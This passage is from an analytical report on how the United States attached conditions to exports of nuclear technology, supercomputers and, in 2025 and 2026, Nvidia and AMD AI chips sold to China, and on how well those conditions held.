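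If the Saudi agreement takes effect, the Emirates will have grounds to use its clause. Menton expects that other partners may ask for similar treatment, but that some of the Saudi terms would be hard to copy because they depend on a promise to work only with American suppliers. The Emirates already has South Korean reactors. Its programme runs well on imported fuel, so it might choose not to use the clause, but it would have less reason to hold back if Saudi Arabia began to enrich uranium.

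### South Korea asks again

South Korea needs American consent to enrich or reprocess material covered by its 123 agreement, which the two countries renewed in 2015. The renewal allowed some early steps in spent-fuel research and set up a commission of senior officials to consider further requests, but it did not give general consent to enrichment or reprocessing.

In November 2025 the United States and South Korea published a joint fact sheet in which the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. This support was subject to American law and the existing 123 agreement, so South Korea still needed consent for particular activities. The fact sheet also set out $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States and American approval for South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines. The 123 agreement bars military use,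 so fuel for the submarines would need a separate legal basis.

The statement has changed expectations more than rights. Menton wrote in September 2026 that Washington had "already opened the door" to both activities. South Korea has a better economic case than Saudi Arabia because it has more than twenty reactors to fuel and its storage pools are filling up. Squassoni objects that the same processes yield bomb material whoever runs them, and that a friendly government can change its aims. She reports that experts in Japan, which has both technologies, often privately describe them as insurance in case the country ever wants a weapon.

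In 1975, American officials defended treating Japan differently from South Korea by citing Japan's larger nuclear programme and South Korea's border with North Korea. South Korea now runs more reactors than Japan, but it still borders North Korea, which has since built nuclear weapons.

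## Did conditions on supercomputers hold?

Unlike a power reactor, a computer needs no fuel that its supplier could withhold, and its owner can run almost any program on it. From the 1960s onwards, the United States allowed sales of powerful computers to France, the Soviet Union and India on condition that nobody used them for weapons. The condition held best in India, where someone appointed by the United States monitored who used the machine. But the Indian laboratories barred from using it built their own computers. In the 1990s, the United States repeatedly loosened its restrictions as ordinary computers became as fast as the machines those restrictions covered.

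### France and the ban on weapons work

In April 1964 the Johnson administration's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* ruled out assistance that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of France's effort to build an independent nuclear force. The ban covered advanced computers, which weapons designers use to simulate explosions they would otherwise have to test.

Later that year Secretary of State Dean Rusk considered two computer sales to France alongside a French request for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, he recommended supplying the uranium, because the United States had promised it in a 1959 agreement and a refusal would look like breaking its word. No such agreement covered the computers, and he had not yet decided whether blocking their sale would slow the French programme enough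 to justify interfering with trade.

The best-known machine in the dispute was the Control Data 6600, the fastest computer of its day. Washington would not release such machines for French weapons work, as set out in letters between the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, and the French finance minister, Michel Debré. France could still buy advanced computers for other purposes if it gave special assurances about their use. Kissinger (1971), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, records that President Nixon then limited this requirement to computers that could move more than 200 million bits a second.

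It is hard to tell how well France kept its promises. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, wrote that if Washington refused the French weapons laboratory a new computer, the laboratory might combine "several less advanced US computers that they already have". He evidently assumed that these computers could do weapons calculations. But some may have been slow enough to export without a promise, so his remark does not prove that France broke one.

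The ban did not stop France from testing a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. It may have delayed the test, but French authorities did not support thermonuclear research until 1966, which could also explain the time France took. Billaud and Journé show this late support in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, drawing on Pierre Billaud's experience in the programme.

The refusal also encouraged France to build up its own computer industry. In 1966, de Gaulle's government launched a national computer plan as part of his policy of independence (Kuo 2022, *Plan Calcul*). The plan produced a new company, CII. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (Agar 2024), a history based on British records, attributes the plan partly to the American refusal to supply computers for the French bomb.

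CII soon became a problem for American export controls. It wanted to sell and even manufacture computers in Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Romania, and France went ahead in Romania without CoCom's approval. Even with CII, French weapons designers still depended on American suppliers, and in the mid-1970s they ordered a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600.

### How a second computer company upset the ban

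By then the United States was secretly helping France with its missiles and nuclear safety. Kissinger had told the French in 1974 that he would sympathetically consider a request for the 7600, and the Defense Department had seen no problem with it. France placed the order through Control Data's French affiliate. But the written policy still banned the sale, and officials at the State and Commerce Departments were reluctant to license it.

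Officials had repeatedly told IBM that it could not sell advanced computers for French weapons design. It held back, then found out that a competitor had taken the order. In 1975, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt set out three options in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*: end the ban, make a single exception for Control Data, or approve one large computer and let France choose the manufacturer. They preferred the last, because IBM would be less likely to complain. Other officials wanted to make the sale depend on France signing the treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, or on stricter French controls on nuclear exports. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that one computer would persuade France to do either.

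Kissinger rejected their recommendation, but in May 1976 he asked President Ford to approve a similar exception. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he argued that the French programme was now too advanced for a refusal to achieve much. He wanted to withhold news of the approval until after satisfactory talks with President Giscard d'Estaing, and hoped the approval would make France more willing to tighten the rules on selling reprocessing plants. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum.

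American officials no longer saw French nuclear weapons as something to obstruct, so the reason for the condition had largely gone. IBM's complaint shows another difficulty, which is that a company obeying an export ban has good reason to object when the government exempts a competitor, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to exempt it too.

### British computers for a Soviet physics institute

Soviet orders mattered to Britain's computer industry, even though the Soviet Union was an adversary. In the winter of 1969 the chairman of International Computers Limited (ICL), the country's main computer company, visited Moscow and came back expecting orders worth £50 million to £100 million from Eastern Europe over five years. He also hoped to persuade the Soviet Union to base its new commercial computers on an ICL design instead of IBM's. First he needed CoCom to approve two machines, one for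 Gosplan, the state planning agency.

ICL's machines contained American components, so Washington had leverage beyond its vote in CoCom. The two governments had agreed that Britain could sell all but the most powerful computers to the communist bloc, but not the knowledge needed to make them. In return, the United States would keep supplying parts. The two governments interpreted this agreement very differently. Prime Minister Harold Wilson wanted "maximum pressure" on the Americans, without revealing the size of the expected orders in case IBM heard about them. If Washington refused, ministers would consider exporting the machines anyway.

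In 1970 the United States blocked another ICL sale, of two 1906A computers worth over £5 million, to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov. The institute had the world's most powerful particle accelerator, and Western physicists worked there. Wilson's successor, Edward Heath, appealed to Nixon personally, arguing that such a sale mattered far more to Britain's small economy than to America's. Nixon agreed in May 1971, and Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador of the decision that month in order to "get some political credit", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

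According to Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament, Heath declined to give details in March when Members of Parliament asked whether Nixon wanted on-site inspection and limits on how the computers operated. In July he told them only that the contract would be designed to ensure "solely" peaceful use (Hansard, 1971). Because the safeguards were secret, outsiders could not judge whether they were strict or whether Soviet scientists followed them.

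Any such safeguards would have had to detect weapons calculations, which is difficult even if a supplier stations staff beside a computer and requires a record of every job it runs. The record might show that a program ran for nine hours and used most of the memory, but not whether it was simulating a particle beam or a warhead. To find out, an inspector would have to read the program and understand the physics. A scientist could also disguise a weapons calculation as one from another field, since civilian and military programs often use the same equations.

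Nixon also made his approval of this one sale conditional on Britain supporting "tight controls" on computers and technology when CoCom next reviewed its lists.

Those rules allowed more and more exceptions. In 1974 the United States raised the limit for a simplified approval procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits a second, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*. American companies asked for more exemptions from CoCom's rules than companies from any other country. Christopher Ewart-Biggs, a British diplomat in Paris, thought CoCom was making the Soviet build-up only "marginally more expensive", but Johnson (1973), in *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the National Security Council*, reports that all the American agencies considered the system effective.

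Both may have been right about different things. The controls did not stop Soviet computing, since the Soviet Union and its allies chose to copy IBM's System/360, which also disappointed ICL. But in *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, Cappiello (2010) finds that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet technology policy.

### India's guarded Cray

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, which much of its farming depends on. American officials worried because India had already tested a nuclear device, and because its close ties with Moscow meant the technology might reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that negotiators had tentatively agreed on safeguards after a year of deadlock. The machine would cost $15 million, and India wanted at least two.

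India asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled for the single-processor X-MP/14 in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* described the deal as the first American sale of such advanced computing technology to a non-Western country. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the smaller machine met India's needs and used an identical processor. If so, the concession limited India's computing power but did not keep the technology out of the country.

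The limits on users had more effect. The computer went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi, and the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) says the computer stayed under direct American security until 1994. According to an account in Geospatial World, a trade magazine, the Americans appointed a gatekeeper who kept a strict watch on who came in and what they were processing.

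The space agency badly needed more computing power, because its own machine took 12 to 18 hours to process a single aircraft radar image. The agency ruled out the Cray because of the gatekeeper and looked at computers built in India. The weather centre also turned away Indian aeronautical engineers, and Indian newspapers complained of "American highhandedness". *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) recounts that Cray's officials cited those complaints as proof that the safeguards worked.

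Complaints from people who had been refused access are fairly good evidence that the condition held. These users had no reason to flatter the United States, and their accounts match the space agency's experience. An approved user could still have run a disguised calculation, but this would have been much riskier than at an unwatched site because someone was checking both visitors and jobs.

The safeguards also hindered civilian science. Radar images can help map floods and crops, but they also have military uses, and whoever controlled access had no simple way to allow the civilian work without the military work. Excluding the whole space agency was easier to enforce than judging each job.

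### Did the refusals create India's own supercomputers?

The United States did not release the second machine, which the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore had hoped to get. The Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in 1988, and the centre completed its first PARAM supercomputer in 1991. Indians often describe PARAM as India's response to the American refusal.

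The dates support part of that account. The government founded the centre soon after the long negotiation over the first Cray, when its officials knew how little control they would have over an American machine. But the National Aeronautical Laboratory in Bangalore had begun work on its Flosolver computer by 1986, while the Cray talks were still deadlocked. Cheap processors were also making it practical around the world to build a fast computer by linking many slow ones, so India would probably have tried this without the restrictions. The restrictions seem to have made the centre's project more urgent and easier to fund, and guaranteed it some customers. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, could not use the Cray and built its own parallel computer.

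India's PARAM linked British-made processors called transputers, so it reduced the country's dependence on American computers but not on foreign chips. Such a machine is fast only if programmers can divide a problem among its processors, and they had to rewrite many existing programs to do so. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) reported a claim by the makers of Flosolver, another Indian machine, that it matched the power of the weather centre's Cray for 5 million rupees, against 200 million for the Cray. The makers wanted the order, and even if their claim was accurate, the Cray design was about a decade old by then.

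However, GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), an American audit, found that the high-performance computers built by India, China and Russia had limited capability. India could therefore replace the old machine it had been allowed to buy, but not the best ones on the market. That replacement still weakened the American condition, because a weapons laboratory does not need the world's fastest computer. The United States had designed its first hydrogen bombs with machines far slower than PARAM.

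### The arrangement with Japan

American restrictions would have achieved little if India could have bought a comparable computer from Japan. In the 1980s American and Japanese companies made nearly all the world's supercomputers, and the two governments agreed to apply common controls and security conditions to their exports. Coordinating two supplier countries was far easier than getting all of CoCom to agree. Agar notes that by the early 1990s the United States and Japan were negotiating the rules between themselves and only consulting Britain and other European governments.

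Buyers of the most powerful machines had to follow a security plan, which might restrict who could log in and let the supplier's staff inspect the site. The American and Japanese governments also restricted foreigners' access to supercomputers at home. According to an American record in the CIA's files, Japan had refused three dozen visa applications on these grounds. Most American agencies wanted to strictly ban people from communist countries from using computers owned by the US government, but the Energy Department and the White House science office disagreed.

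Security plans could stop a sale when the buyer would not accept them. American officials at first rejected a Cray computer for an Israeli military site because the site was closed to American staff. A company official called the site a "black hole", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. In late 1995 the United States changed its definition of a supercomputer, and the Cray was no longer fast enough to count as one. It therefore did not need a security plan, and officials approved the sale even though Israel had not opened the site.

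Another Israeli case shows how networks made it harder to control who used a machine. In 1989 the United States refused to let Cray sell a supercomputer to the Technion, a university doing missile research. Cray later sold one to a computing centre that served Israel's leading universities over a network, and Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* notes that the Technion was one of them. Scientists there could use the machine without entering the computer room, so a gatekeeper like the one in New Delhi would have had to check network accounts as well as visitors.

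### Why the speed limits kept rising

The new definition used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of how fast a computer could run in principle. In 1994 the American and Japanese governments raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. In January 1996 the United States divided all countries into four groups, with no limit for close allies and a near-total ban for countries such as Iran and North Korea. Civilian buyers in the third group, which included China, India, Israel and Russia, could get any computer below a set limit without an individual American licence. That limit rose as follows.

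| Date of decision | Limit for civilian buyers in the third group (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Military buyers in the same countries faced lower limits until August 2000. For the second group, which included South Korea and most of South America, the government doubled the limit to 20,000 in July 1999 and planned to review it every six months, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

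A fixed limit becomes outdated as ordinary products get faster. Suppose a company's office server runs at 3,500 MTOPS in 1996 and each new model doubles in speed every 18 months. The server reaches the 7,000 MTOPS limit in 1997 and is twice as fast as the limit by 1999. It is still an office server, but the company now needs a licence to sell it to a Chinese bank. Officials must either examine thousands of harmless sales or raise the limit. CEPA's *H200 a perspective on export control failures* mentions a 1999 Apple television advertisement that presented a desktop Mac as "dangerous" because its speed brought it under export restrictions.

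Computer companies had been complaining about the rules for decades. Phenomenal World (2021) reports that in the 1970s William Norris, the head of Control Data, told the Pentagon that its inconsistent reviews of sales to Eastern Europe were creating an "adversarial" relationship with industry. By 1993 the Defense Department agreed that the limits were unrealistically low, according to *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, called the cost to exporters "a significant factor" but said he did not know how to quantify it.

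The 1995 change relied heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study that also became much of the basis for a new agreement with Japan. *Building on the Basics* concluded that computers up to about 7,000 MTOPS would soon be too widely available to control. GAO objected that the study had little evidence for this and had not examined what countries of concern might do with the machines. GAO also found that American companies' subsidiaries still dominated foreign sales, with limited competition from Japan and Germany, so China could not simply have bought an equivalent machine elsewhere.

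GAO's point weakens the argument that foreign rivals made the limits useless, but not the argument about ordinary processors, because a buyer could link many small American computers that needed no licence. Kissinger had expected the French to do this in 1976, and the Indian programme did so with British chips. The National Academies' *High-Performance Computing* noted in 1994 that leading-edge computing became mainstream within a few years. Each increase in the limit therefore gave up some control, but much less than the figures suggest. Congress was not entirely persuaded, and in 1997 it required exporters to give notice of many sales to the third group and required officials to visit the machines afterwards.

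### What can a computer supplier still withhold?

Russia's purchases of American supercomputers show that a supplier can do little once a computer has reached the wrong user. In January 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister revealed that his ministry had bought the machines, although the United States had refused to allow such exports. The nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov had also obtained 16 IBM machines through European middlemen, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers*. The Acronym Institute (1998) reports that IBM tried to recall them, but the reseller refused to cooperate and IBM could only stop doing business with it. The laboratory kept the computers. Washington could punish the companies involved, but it had no further deliveries to withhold, as a supplier of reactor fuel would.

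A supplier does have some influence through repairs and spare parts, which mattered for a complicated machine like the Cray. The promise of a better computer can also encourage a buyer to comply with the conditions. When India bought the X-MP/14, the American and Indian governments agreed to consult regularly so that later American exports would keep up with new technology. In the model, such a promise raises V, the value of continued supply. But the buyer has to believe the promise, and the refusal to sell India a second computer gave it reason to doubt.

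Fast obsolescence weakens the threat to withhold repairs, since an owner cares less about losing service for a computer it plans to replace. It also shortens the time the supplier has to guard the machine. Plutonium from the CIRUS reactor will remain usable in weapons for thousands of years, but the United States needed to guard the New Delhi Cray only until India could get similar computing power elsewhere. By 1996, two years after American security ended there, Cray's successor company was offering India much faster machines, and Indian computer makers were worried about the competition.

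## What conditions came with AI chips for China, and why did so few arrive?

In 2025 the United States tried selling China a deliberately weakened chip, the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. In April the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July, during trade talks in which China was using its control of rare earths as leverage, US officials promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and few sales followed.

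No published regulation supported the 15 percent deal, and its legal basis was doubtful. American law forbids charging a fee to consider an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December 2025 President Trump nevertheless offered a similar deal on the H200, a much faster chip, for 25 percent, and this time BIS published detailed conditions.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

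The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been reviewing applications to export H200 chips to China under a presumption of denial, so it normally refused them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exporters that meet a list of conditions. BIS can still refuse an exporter that meets all of them.

The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory, and it often determines how fast an AI model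 runs. AMD's MI325X comes just under both limits, while Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds them.

The other conditions depend on promises and evidence from several parties.

| Condition | Who vouches for it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is within the performance limits | The exporter, then an American laboratory | BIS, by ordering another test |
| Exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers | The exporter, with supporting data | BIS, from order books and factory plans |
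| Exports stay within 50 percent of American shipments | The exporter, with evidence | BIS, from company and customs records |
| No military or weapons use, and no blacklisted parties | The exporter | American officials, through intelligence or visits |
| The buyer screens its customers | The buyer describes its procedures, and the exporter passes the description to BIS | Anyone with access to the buyer's records |
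| The buyer names remote users from China and seven other places | The buyer, through the exporter | Anyone with access to the buyer's login records |
| Cloud companies pass on trained models only to disclosed users | The buyer, through the exporter | Anyone who can trace a model to the chips that trained it |
| The buyer's site is physically secure | The exporter describes the site | A visitor to the site |
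| The importer pays a 25 percent tariff (under a separate measure) | The importer declares the value | American customs officers |

The rule commits BIS to "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by any method it considers appropriate. BIS can do much of the checking on performance, supply and quantity in the United States, but it needs information from inside a Chinese company to check the conditions on use.

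The laboratory test is probably the easiest condition to enforce, because it happens before the chips leave the United States. The laboratory must be American and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee, and it chooses its own sample from each batch. The exporter picks and pays the laboratory, which could make the laboratory lenient, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can disqualify it at any time. The BIS press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) described the test as verifying "performance and security", but the rule mentions only the chip's technical capabilities.

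The promise about factory capacity is harder to judge. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS would have to work out what TSMC would have made for American customers if Nvidia had not ordered chips for China.

The limits on remote use are demanding as written. A Chinese cloud company rents computing power to remote customers, most of them in China. To comply, it would have to name everyone who might use the H200s and keep the list up to date. It would also have to promise not to transfer model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to any undisclosed user without BIS's permission. Alibaba lets anyone download the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the rule would stop it from doing so with a model trained on licensed H200s, but outsiders would struggle to prove which chips had trained a published model.

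The tariff works because the rule covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia therefore has to ship the chips from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the duty and the laboratory tests them, before sending them to China. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests this may be how the government collects its 25 percent without breaking the ban on licence fees.

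### How the 50 percent cap works

The cap compares a chip's exports to China and Macau with its shipments to customers in the United States, from its commercial launch there until the date of the application. If C is the number sent to China and U the number shipped to American customers, the exporter must show that

C ≤ 0.5 × U

The regulation measures both sides in total TPP, but for a single type of chip this gives the same result as counting units.

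If exporters shipped all of the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS approved by May 2026, and BIS counted them together, American customers would need to have received at least twice as many, or 1,758,000. Shipping all 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell would have required American customers to receive 6.8 million.

BIS probably counts Nvidia's and AMD's chips separately. The regulation compares exports with American shipments of "the same" product, so AMD cannot use Nvidia's American sales to justify its own exports. AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia and may reach its cap sooner. To export all the chips covered by just three of its approvals, about 75,000 each, AMD would need to have shipped about 450,000 MI325Xs to American customers.

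The cap also applies to exports, not approvals. Suppose Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, which would allow 500,000 for China, and ten Chinese companies that have not yet received any each want 75,000. BIS could approve all ten applications, or 750,000 chips in total. Nvidia would have to stop after exporting 500,000, unless it had by then sold more in America and cited those sales in a new application. The regulation does not specify which of the ten companies would not receive their chips.

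Nvidia must give BIS its American total when it applies for a license, but the figure isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to the cap. The cap also doesn't measure who is ahead in overall computing power, because it leaves out the newer chips that Americans can buy and the chips that China makes for itself.

### Who got approval

On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes this as the most detailed disclosure in the law's history. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips requested, or about a quarter.

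The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) breaks down some of the approvals by manufacturer. Tencent and its subsidiary could buy about 75,000 chips from each of Nvidia and AMD, and so could ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The ride-hailing company DiDi could buy 75,000 from AMD and 24,780 from Nvidia. BIS may have limited each buyer to 75,000 chips per manufacturer, since that figure recurs so often.

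About 31 percent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as companies it believes work with the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review.

The approvals did not necessarily break the rule's ban on military use. The rule uses the export regulations' definition of a "military end user", and a company on the Pentagon list does not automatically meet it. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, adds that the Pentagon put some of the buyers on its list only after BIS had approved their licences. McGuire's objection is still serious. If the Pentagon considers a company part of China's military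 economy, an exporter's assurance that its chips will have only civilian uses deserves close checking.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation that found similar problems further down the supply chain. Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble them into servers. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of the Chinese military. The House committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

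### Why the chips did not arrive

None of the approved chips had shipped by May. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that deliveries had begun but were still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The American conditions may have caused some of the delay, since exporters had to collect certifications and arrange tests. But by autumn the main obstacle was the Chinese government.

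Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. One source said several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips in recent months. The companies evidently wanted more, since by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, roughly three times as much as a year before.

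Beijing had attached its own conditions to the H200. According to a July report in *The Information*, cited by CNA, officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers to train AI models but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference, the work of running a finished model. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Nvidia's hardware and software are hard to replace for training a large model, which requires thousands of chips to work closely together for weeks. Inference is easier to divide among less capable chips. The policy lets companies buy American chips where China most needs them and keeps a large market for Chinese manufacturers.

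Another restriction may explain why so many chips were in Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing required companies to keep most of the chips the United States allows them to buy outside the mainland. The American rule still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants to install H200s in a third country such as Malaysia. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Chinese officials treat it as separate from the mainland for imports. Hong Kong may therefore be one of the few places where a Chinese company could keep the chips without breaking either government's rules.

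China's ministries did not comment to Reuters on the import limits, so Beijing's motives are partly inferred. Reuters attributes the limits to a fear of depending on American technology, and the H20 episode had given Beijing good reason for that fear. Washington stopped those sales in April 2025 because its policy had changed, not because any buyer had broken a condition. In the earlier model, such a buyer sees a high r, the chance of losing its supply even if it behaves well. Keeping imports small also lowers V, the value of continued supply, so Beijing has less to lose the next time Washington threatens to stop sales. The requirement to give BIS a list of cloud customers may have been another reason for Beijing's reluctance, though no Chinese official has said so on record.

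### The $2.4 billion quarter and the halt

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the three months to 25 October, and that it had stopped shipping them. Hopper is the generation that includes the H200. The sales to China were about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter.

The sales figure is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000, which fits the report that several companies received 10,000 each, but 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. In mid-July, Kessler had described shipments to both the mainland and Hong Kong as trivial, so nearly all of the stockpile would have had to arrive after that. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of those chips as sales, perhaps because customers had not taken ownership, or the two unnamed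 sources may have overestimated the number. The revenue figure is better evidence of how many chips Nvidia had sold, because the company reported it to investors and could face penalties for misleading them.

The tariff on these sales would have come to about $600 million if customs officers valued the chips at their sale price. If Nvidia and AMD had sold all the approved chips at $30,000 each, the government would have collected about $6.6 billion.

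Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's import limits would be enough to explain the halt, since Nvidia had little to gain from adding to a stockpile. But the company was also under political pressure at home. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On 16 November, the day before the announcement, Commerce issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, after pressure from Trump.

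Chinese companies could still buy less powerful Nvidia products. CNA cites an October Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Nvidia designed the card to comply with the export limits, so the January conditions apparently do not apply to it. If the buyers receive these cards, China may get much more American computing power from them than from the chips that the conditions cover.

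### The arguments for and against the sale

Kessler defended the January rule by arguing that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He added that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

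The commercial argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China is that engineers who write programs for them get used to Nvidia's software and find it hard to switch. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has less reason to help Huawei or another domestic manufacturer improve its chips. The sales would also continue to bring in revenue for American companies, which spend some of it on developing the next generation of chips.

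Beijing's behaviour partly supports this argument, since Chinese officials would be unlikely to restrict a chip their companies want unless they too thought dependence on Nvidia mattered. But it also weakens the case for the sale. If Beijing allows H200s only for training and reserves most other work for Chinese chips, the United States supplies the chips China finds hardest to make, while Chinese manufacturers keep the customers they need to improve.

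Opponents doubt that a condition can keep the chips from the Chinese military. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, says she has met no American who thinks "we should let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us". She accuses Huang of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China, and says he and his friends in the administration stand to make a lot of money. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether companies can be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". He asks mainly because of reports of smuggling, but his question applies equally to the January rule, which relies on the exporter to vouch for most of the conditions.

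The disagreement depends partly on how soon Chinese companies could make a comparable chip. If they could within a year or two, refusing to sell the H200 would cost American companies revenue and delay China only briefly. CNA reports that the H200 still has capabilities that Chinese alternatives lack, so a refusal would probably have some effect for now. The opponents have a stronger argument about military use. An army can benefit from a model that a civilian company trained on an H200 without owning the chip itself, and the rule's ban on giving military users access to such models would be very hard to enforce.

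### Nvidia's lobbying and the AI Overwatch Act

Huang lobbied for months before Trump allowed the H200 sales. Nvidia also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, but the administration did not agree (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The measure would have given American companies first claim on AI chips that manufacturers wanted to sell to China. At the December 2026 hearing, its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States at the time, but told Banks he did not recall saying so. The January rule has a similar aim but relies on Nvidia's own assurance that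 exports to China will not delay American orders.

Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Banks's new proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Congressional leaders were circulating revised texts in November, so the two accounts may describe different drafts.

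According to Eastland, the administration already refuses to sell Blackwell chips to China, and the act would stop this president or the next from reversing that policy as quickly as Trump reversed the policy on the H200. The act would not end H200 sales, Eastland says, because the H200 is a generation behind Blackwell. Miller similarly argues that the nuclear laws of the 1970s made American threats more credible by writing them into statute.

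On 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the defence bill. People familiar with the talks expected congressional leaders to publish the final text within days. Both houses still had to pass the bill, as they have done with a defence bill every year for half a century, and Trump had to sign it.

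## Why was action on suspected chip diversion through third countries slow?

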